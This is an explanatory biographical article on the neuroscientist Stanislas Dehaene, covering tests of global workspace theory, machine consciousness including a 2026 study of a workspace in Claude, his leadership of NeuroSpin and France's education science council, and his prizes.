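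Both theories made predictions that failed. The researchers found sustained activity at the back of the brain, but not the sustained synchrony that Tononi's theory requires. They could tell from frontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, and they found some synchrony between frontal and visual areas. But they could not tell from frontal activity which way the face or object was turned, although people could plainly see this, and the second burst was mostly missing.

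Defenders of the workspace theory replied that the participants had no reason to attend to the moment when a picture vanished, so it may never have entered the workspace. They also pointed out that everyone could see the pictures, so the experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception, which is what the theory is mainly about. The second point is fair. The first is plausible, but the two sides had agreed on predictions so that neither could explain away a failure. The missing burst counts against the version of the theory that its supporters agreed to test, though it does not refute the theory.

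### Three kinds of computation

If consciousness is a matter of how information moves, a machine could in principle have it. The 2017 *Science* paper with Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider begins with a driver who notices that the fuel light is on, and asks what makes the driver aware of the light and the car unaware of it. It divides computation into three kinds:

| Label | What it means | Example in people |
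|---|---|---|
| C0 | Unconscious processing | Recognising a face from a new angle |
| C1 | Global availability: one piece of information is open to report, memory and planning | Noticing the fuel light and looking for a petrol station |
| C2 | Self-monitoring: the system has information about its own processing | Knowing at once that one has pressed the wrong key |

C0 can affect both reading and learning. People read the word "four" faster after an invisible "4", and they can even learn from rewards they do not consciously perceive. Dehaene and colleagues argue that C1 evolved because an animal has to settle on one course of action. For example, a thirsty elephant may walk up to 50 kilometres to a water hole. To do this, it must combine what it senses with what it remembers, choose a destination and stick to it.

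C2 includes confidence as well as the error signals that Dehaene studied in Oregon. The paper describes two ways a brain could detect its own mistakes. Evidence may keep accumulating after the response and come to favor a different one, or a second circuit may work out the intended response and compare it with the actual one. C1 and C2 can also occur separately. For example, a person may report a thought but badly misjudge how reliable it is.

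In the paper, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider concluded that the neural networks of 2017 mostly did C0, or unconscious, processing. The networks recognised faces and translated sentences, which brains also do unconsciously, but few could estimate how reliable their learned knowledge was. The researchers hoped that engineers would copy the missing functions from the brain.

Many philosophers would object that this account leaves out experience. They distinguish access consciousness, which is the ability to report and use information, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to see red or be in pain, so a machine might have C1 and C2 and feel nothing. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider replied by citing blindsight, in which some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they cannot see. These people cannot report the objects (a loss of C1), think they are guessing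 (a loss of C2), and have also lost their visual experience.

That is a reasonable argument about people. It shows that experience and access tend to disappear together in a human brain, but the brain has many other properties that a computer lacks, and the argument can't show that access would be enough for experience without them.

### What brains did better, "for now"

Dehaene made a broader comparison in *How We Learn* (2020), first published in French in 2018. Much of the book is about teaching, and by 2020 he was chairing the French education ministry's scientific council. He names four pillars of learning. Attention selects what to learn. Active engagement means learners make their own predictions, because passive listeners learn little. Error feedback corrects those predictions. Consolidation, through practice and sleep, makes the new skill automatic and frees the workspace for something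 else, much as the workspace neurons fell quiet in the Stroop simulation.

The full English title of Dehaene's book is *How We Learn: Why Brains Learn Better Than Any Machine... for Now*. According to the book, machines could not yet form abstract concepts, learn from little data, learn from other people, or learn something new in a single trial. It says they also could not systematically recombine what they had learned or work out the underlying grammar of a domain.

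Much of that list is out of date. A current language model can use an invented word correctly after reading its definition once, follow an explanation in ordinary language, and combine familiar operations into long working programs. Dehaene himself now cites a counterexample on grammar. Dehaene and Naccache say they were impressed by a network that trained only on written chess moves and built an internal map of the board.

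The point about data still stands, because children learn to talk from many thousands of times fewer words than a large language model trains on. One-trial learning is a mixed case. A model can use a new word later in the same conversation, but its connections do not change, so it cannot use the word in the next conversation unless another system stores it.

### Squares and baboons

In 2021, Dehaene, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues used geometry as a sharper test of abstraction. They showed people six four-sided shapes at a time. Five were the same apart from size and rotation, and the sixth had one corner out of place. People easily found the odd one among squares and rectangles, but made more errors as the shapes lost their right angles, parallel sides and equal sides. French adults and kindergarten children showed this pattern, as did Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling.

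Baboons learned to pick the odd one out, but they did no better when the shapes were regular. A neural network built for object recognition predicted the baboons' errors well. To predict the human errors, the researchers had to add a model that used discrete properties, such as whether two sides are parallel. Dehaene took this as a sign that humans have a symbolic mental language for shapes that baboons and neural networks lack.

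The part about neural networks was too general. In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues tried similar tests on much larger networks, which had been pretrained on far more data and had no built-in symbols, and found that their responses to geometric shapes were more like those of humans. The difference between humans and baboons remains, but it no longer shows that the human pattern requires a different kind of mechanism from a neural network. Large networks may, however, develop something like symbols during training.

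### A workspace in Claude?

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published evidence of a workspace in its Claude language models. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation, and on 27 July the CEA published *Les grands modèles de langage ont-ils une conscience ?* (2026), an interview with Dehaene about the study.

A language model passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer every position in the text has a long list of numbers, its activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that the model could put into words, since verbal report is also the usual test of consciousness in people. They measured how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, where the model selects its next word:

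*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*).

Here *h* is the activity, and *t*′ is the same position as *t* or a later one. Averaging over positions and a thousand texts captures what a pattern generally makes the model likely to produce, rather than its effect in one context. This gives each word in the vocabulary its own pattern at each layer. The patterns define what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, which accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

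When they asked Claude to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was strong just before it answered "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". This is not very surprising, because they had chosen the patterns for their effect on words. The patterns' effect on silent reasoning is more telling. Claude answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it answers 6 after the pattern for "spider" is swapped for the one for "ant", even though neither animal is named in the question or the answer.

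Routine processing seems to bypass the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude misidentified a Spanish passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked. When they removed the strongest J-space patterns, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. This is close to the 1998 model's division between effortful and automatic work.

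Dehaene and Naccache had read a draft, and their main complaint was that it did not demonstrate ignition. They suggested presenting a stimulus at graded strengths to see whether the J-space switched on suddenly. Later analyses addressed this with blends of two country names,

(1 − *α*) × country B + *α* × country A,

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, activity followed the blend smoothly as *α* rose from 0 to 1. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it settled on one country or the other. This looks like ignition, but the switch appeared in the model's activity as a whole and was only somewhat sharper in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether competition for the J-space mirrors ignition in the brain.

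Another experiment tested control against habit, as Dehaene and Naccache had suggested. Claude read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either France or a different country. Removing the "France" pattern from the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing a habitual response.

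Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between Claude and the brain. The brain's workspace sustains its own activity through loops, whereas activity in Claude passes through the layers once for each piece of text, although the text it writes feeds back in. The J-space holds about 25 word patterns at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, but those patterns seem to amount to only about six distinct ideas. Because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, they doubt that it has any sense of being a continuous self. The brain probably has specialised workspace neurons and Claude does not, but they consider this largely irrelevant to whether a machine can be conscious.

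This is a large change from 2017. Dehaene and Naccache now say that the J-space meets the C1 criterion and shows "preliminary signatures" of C2. The self-monitoring appears only after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which fits the 2017 claim that C1 and C2 can occur separately. They write that if consciousness is defined by function, Claude has many of the ingredients that point to "some degree of consciousness in a machine".

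They are not neutral judges. The study used their theory as its template, so they share in its success, and Dehaene acknowledges using Claude to help with the first draft of the commentary. The experiments do have some outside support. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download.

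A critic could now make a stronger version of the old objection, that Claude has a workspace and obviously feels nothing, so the theory must be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache reply that this argument rests entirely on the assumption that Claude obviously feels nothing. They expect the problem of experience to disappear once scientists understand how conscious information is processed, and they suspect that people who insist on a missing ingredient are dualists without knowing it. Anthropic is more cautious and says it is unclear whether any experiment could prove that Claude does or does not have experiences.

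The charge of dualism doesn't apply to every critic. Integrated information theory does not involve a soul or a vital spark, yet it implies that a conventional digital computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran, because it ties consciousness to how the physical parts act on one another. Dehaene's case for machines therefore depends on the workspace theory being right about people, which the 2025 test did not settle.

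## What has he led, and how has his work been recognised?

In a July 2026 interview about Claude, the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission, introduced Dehaene as scientific director of NeuroSpin and head of its cognitive neuroimaging unit. NeuroSpin is the CEA's brain-imaging centre at Saclay, near Paris. The Cognitive Neuroimaging Unit (UNICOG), a joint INSERM-CEA team, is one of the centre's five research units, according to the CEA's *NeuroSpin* (2020). Biographies often treat the centre and the unit as one.

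### The unit and the centre

Dehaene writes in his CV that he has directed the unit since 2002, and the *Le Monde* profile *Stanislas Dehaene, des neurosciences aux sciences de l’éducation* reports that he founded it that year. Some biographies give the year as 2001. Others wrongly state that he has directed it since 1989, but he only joined INSERM that year, as a researcher in Mehler's laboratory.

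Several of the scientists who later tested or extended Dehaene's ideas trained with him. Lionel Naccache finished his thesis in 2002, Véronique Izard and Claire Sergent finished theirs in 2006, and Sid Kouider was a postdoctoral fellow from 2003 to 2005. Izard's experiment with newborns is among the best evidence for an inborn number sense, and Sergent's experiment with faint sounds is among the best for ignition. Both results may well be right, but they are weaker evidence than the same results would be from laboratories with no stake in his ideas.

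NeuroSpin opened in 2007, five years after the unit began. Denis Le Bihan, a pioneer of diffusion MRI, was its founding director, according to his researcher profile. Diffusion MRI follows the movement of water in the brain and can trace the fibres that connect its regions. Dehaene and Le Bihan had shared the Louis D. Prize, a French research award, in 2003.

Dehaene took over from Le Bihan as director of NeuroSpin between February 2017, when his CV did not yet mention the post, and October 2019. That month he attended the opening of a new microscope for recording the activity of neurons, and the Fondation Bettencourt Schueller's *NeuroSpin : Deep Imaging Plateform* (2019) calls him the centre's director. Le Bihan gave the talk on NeuroSpin's first ten years at an anniversary meeting in February 2018, but he might have done so as its founder even if he was no longer director.

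Dehaene no longer runs NeuroSpin. A CEA staff chart (2025), dated 1 January, shows him as head of both NeuroSpin and UNICOG, but the CEA's *#SDC 2026* (2026), a programme of public talks for that March, names Cyril Poupon as director of NeuroSpin. So Dehaene handed over the centre in 2025 or early 2026, became its scientific director and continued to lead UNICOG.

### What a stronger magnet shows

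Harvard tempted Dehaene several times, according to the *Le Monde* profile, but he stayed in France, partly because he thought NeuroSpin a "remarkable" centre. Its main attraction is its magnets. MRI detects hydrogen nuclei, mostly those in water, which behave like tiny magnets. Inside the scanner slightly more of them point along the magnetic field than against it, and only this surplus produces a signal. As a fraction of all the nuclei, the surplus is about

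γℏ*B* / (2*kT*),

where *B* is the strength of the field in tesla, *T* is the temperature, and γ, ℏ and *k* are physical constants. At body temperature this comes to about 10 nuclei in a million at 3 tesla, the strength of a good hospital scanner, and 23 in a million at 7 tesla.

Researchers can use the extra signal to see finer detail. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, and smaller cubes contain fewer nuclei. A cube with 1.2-millimetre edges has about a sixteenth of the volume of one with 3-millimetre edges, a common size in functional MRI, so its signal would be very weak without a stronger magnet.

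*Seeing the Mind* (2023), a collection of Dehaene's short essays about brain images, includes a picture taken at this scale with NeuroSpin's 7-tesla scanner. It shows the brain of one volunteer who could read English and French. The reading area appears as small scattered patches, like those that Zhan and colleagues found in their bilinguals. Dehaene compares the sight to pointing a new telescope at a star and discovering a galaxy. The patches are visible partly because the picture shows a single brain. Most earlier images of reading were averages over a few dozen people, and averaging blurs small features because no two brains have quite the same layout.

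The volunteer saw strings of letters ranging from implausible combinations of rare letters to real words. The visual areas at the back of the brain responded equally to all of them. Further along, in the temporal lobe and especially in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, only strings that looked like plausible words produced much activity. Dehaene suspects that good readers have neurons tuned to frequent letters, pairs of letters, word roots and perhaps whole words. A 7-tesla scan can't confirm this, since even a 1.2-millimetre cube of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons. He says that testing the idea will require recordings from single cells.

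Many other questions need only an ordinary 3-tesla scanner. Dehaene and Marie Amalric used one to scan professional mathematicians while they judged whether statements were true, such as "The Euclidean orthogonal group has exactly two connected components". Mathematical statements of every kind activated parietal and lower temporal regions on both sides of the brain. Equally difficult statements about history and other subjects activated different regions. Humanities and social science teachers did not show the mathematical pattern when they heard the advanced statements, but much simpler ones, such as that any number times zero is zero, activate the same mathematical regions in everybody.

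The mathematicians also had less activity than other people in the face area of the right hemisphere. According to *Le Monde*, the areas for mathematics "push aside" the area for faces. Dehaene is more careful in the book, where he says he does not know whether learning mathematics causes the difference or whether it existed before school and drew some children to numbers. He also does not know whether mathematicians are worse with faces, though he says he finds faces "quite challenging" himself.

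Much of Dehaene's research is about what school does to the brain, so the ability to scan children at 7 tesla is important for his work. The CEA's *Lettre N°39* (2025) reports that NeuroSpin produced the first 7-tesla images in France of a six-year-old's brain. French children learn to read at that age, so researchers may be able to watch the small patches of the brain that respond to written words as they form. NeuroSpin also has an 11.7-tesla scanner for people, which raises the surplus of nuclei aligned with the magnetic field to about 39 in a million.

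### The chair

The Collège de France awards no degrees and enrols no students. It expects its professors to lecture on their own research, with new material each year. Unusually, its chairs do not belong permanently to a subject. When a professor leaves, the remaining professors decide which field should have the next chair.

The Collège de France appointed Dehaene in September 2005 to a chair that it describes as newly created. New chairs are not especially unusual under its system, but a new one means that the professors choose the field as well as the person. Changeux already held a chair there in the biology of communication between cells, and Dehaene's added the experimental study of thought. At 40, he was one of the Collège's youngest professors.

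Dehaene gave his inaugural lecture as a professor in 2006. Its title, "Vers une science de la vie mentale" ("Towards a science of mental life"), echoed William James, who defined psychology in 1890 as the science of mental life. Dehaene proposed that psychology can discover general laws of thought, much as physics discovers laws of nature, and explain them by the workings of the brain. His account of how people compare numbers was a model of this approach, but an unusually favourable case, because few kinds of thinking can be measured so quickly or produce such a regular curve.

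His courses have since moved beyond numbers. In his 2017–18 course, he argued that the human brain is unique because of recursion, the ability to apply a rule repeatedly to its own result. Recursion lets people put one clause inside another, or think about what someone else thinks about a third person's thoughts. Dehaene argued that language, mathematics and music depend on it, and he pursued the same idea in later experiments with geometric shapes. His chair announced an event on how brains and machines represent language in 2021, and a series of lectures on school mathematics in 2025. In 2026 he lectured on consciousness.

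### Advising the education ministry

In 2010 Jean-Michel Blanquer, then the official in charge of France's schools, invited Dehaene to join a scientific council at the education ministry. Blanquer had read Dehaene's book *La Bosse des maths* some years earlier. He became education minister in 2017, and on 10 January 2018 he set up a larger body, the Scientific Council for Education (CSEN in French), with Dehaene as president. A month earlier, an international test of fourth-graders' reading had shown that French scores had been falling since 2001, which strengthened the case for the council. Dehaene called the result unworthy of a great country.

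The council advises the minister and has no power to change what schools do. The ministry's aims, quoted in AFP's *Education* (2018), are to give debates about education "solid scientific foundations" and gradually spread a culture of research through the school system. The council's subjects include teacher training and textbooks. *Il faut mettre en valeur les talents de l'enfant*, a later interview by Cuneo and Pairo-Vasseur (2019), also describes promoting research in the classroom as part of the council's role.

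Opposition had begun before the council met. After Dehaene's appointment was announced in November 2017, the primary teachers' union SNUipp-FSU organised a protest by sixty researchers, most of them close to the previous government, according to Le Figaro's *Neurosciences : la méthode Blanquer pour changer l'école* (2018). Ludomag, a digital education magazine, puts the number at about fifty. The critics feared that neuroscience would have too much influence over teaching.

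They had a point about what brain scans can offer. A scan may show how a child's brain changes as the child learns to read, but it does not show which lessons work best in a classroom. Dehaene insists, for example, that teachers must explicitly teach the rules that link letters to sounds. That is good advice, but the best evidence for it comes from comparing teaching methods in classrooms, and that evidence would support it even without brain scans.

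In reply, Dehaene told *Le Monde* that he wanted to act "independently of any ideology", and that many children from poor families could have a brilliant future but miss it because they do not get suitable teaching. He and Blanquer also pointed to the range of disciplines on the council. It had 21 members, according to *Le Monde*'s *Une boîte à outils pour aider les enseignants à ajuster leur pédagogie* (2018): six cognitive scientists, three philosophers, three specialists in child development, two economists, two sociologists, two education researchers, a linguist, a mathematician and a computer scientist.

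This answers the charge of a takeover by neuroscientists, though two education researchers out of 21 is not many for a council on education. A later CSEN membership list gives some support to both sides. It includes the economist Philippe Aghion, the sociologist Gérald Bronner and the education researcher Pascal Bressoux, but also Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz, who has long worked in Dehaene's unit, and Anne Christophe, who directs the laboratory where he trained under Mehler.

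The council's clearest practical influence has been on testing. It helped to design national tests in language and mathematics that French children take at the start of first grade, about four months later, and at the start of second grade. Dehaene said in 2018 that he wanted to give teachers "a precise idea of each child's progress".

In *Rapid emergence of a maths gender gap in first grade* (2025), Martinot, Dehaene and colleagues analysed the results of more than 2.6 million children. Boys and girls had very similar maths scores when they started first grade, but four months later boys were clearly ahead. After a year the gap was about 0.2 standard deviations, so the average boy scored higher than roughly 58% of girls. The gap appeared in every year studied and in every type of school. Because classmates can differ in age by up to a year, the researchers could separate the effects of age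 and schooling, and found that the gap grew with time at school.

This is a valuable finding, and nobody could have made it so precisely without nationwide tests. It points to the first year of school as the time to intervene, but it does not explain what happens in that year or how to prevent it. It is also not evidence that the tests have improved anyone's reading or arithmetic.

Blanquer left the ministry in 2022, but Dehaene still chairs the council. The CSEN's *Quels usages de l'IA en éducation ?* (2026), the programme of its international conference on AI in schools, lists him as its president. It also lists a later minister, Édouard Geffray, as opening the day. The Collège de France's *Forum Éducation* (2026), for a public conference on 30 September, also lists Dehaene as the council's president.

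### Prizes and academies

In 1999 the James S. McDonnell Foundation, an American charity, gave Dehaene the award that did most for his research. It was one of the foundation's ten Centennial Fellowships, worth $1 million, and he received it for his work on how the brain handles numbers, before he had a chair or his own unit at NeuroSpin. The fellowship was a research grant that ran until 2012, according to his CV, so it averaged about $77,000 a year. He later won much larger grants, including two of about €2.5 million each from the European Research Council, but those lasted only four or five years.

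In 2014 he shared the Brain Prize, a Danish award for neuroscience, with Giacomo Rizzolatti and Trevor Robbins. Rizzolatti is known for discovering mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. Robbins studies how brain chemistry affects attention and self-control. The prize recognised research on complex abilities, which in Dehaene's case were reading and number. The APS, an association of research psychologists, quotes the chair of the prize foundation, Povl Krogsgaard-Larsen, who called the winners "a forceful trio" and praised them for improving the treatment of disease. The praise for improving treatment fits Robbins better than Dehaene, whose work has done more to explain disorders of reading and arithmetic than to treat them.

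The US National Academy of Sciences gave Dehaene an Atkinson Prize, worth $100,000, in January 2024. The academy awards two of these prizes every two years for advances in psychology that matter for "formal and systematic theory", according to its *Join us in congratulating Stanislas Dehaene!*. The prize suits Dehaene, who began with mathematical models and has kept returning to them. The academy cited his work on consciousness, mathematics, reading and language.

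Dehaene has been a member of the French Academy of Sciences since 2005 and a foreign associate of the US National Academy of Sciences since 2010. He is also a fellow of Britain's Royal Society, according to the society's *Professor Stanislas Dehaene FRS*. His CV from February 2017 lists his academies but not the Royal Society, so he was elected after that. Université Paris-Saclay's *Stanislas Dehaene rewarded by the National Academy of Sciences* (2024) also leaves it out of his memberships, so he may have been elected in 2024 or later.
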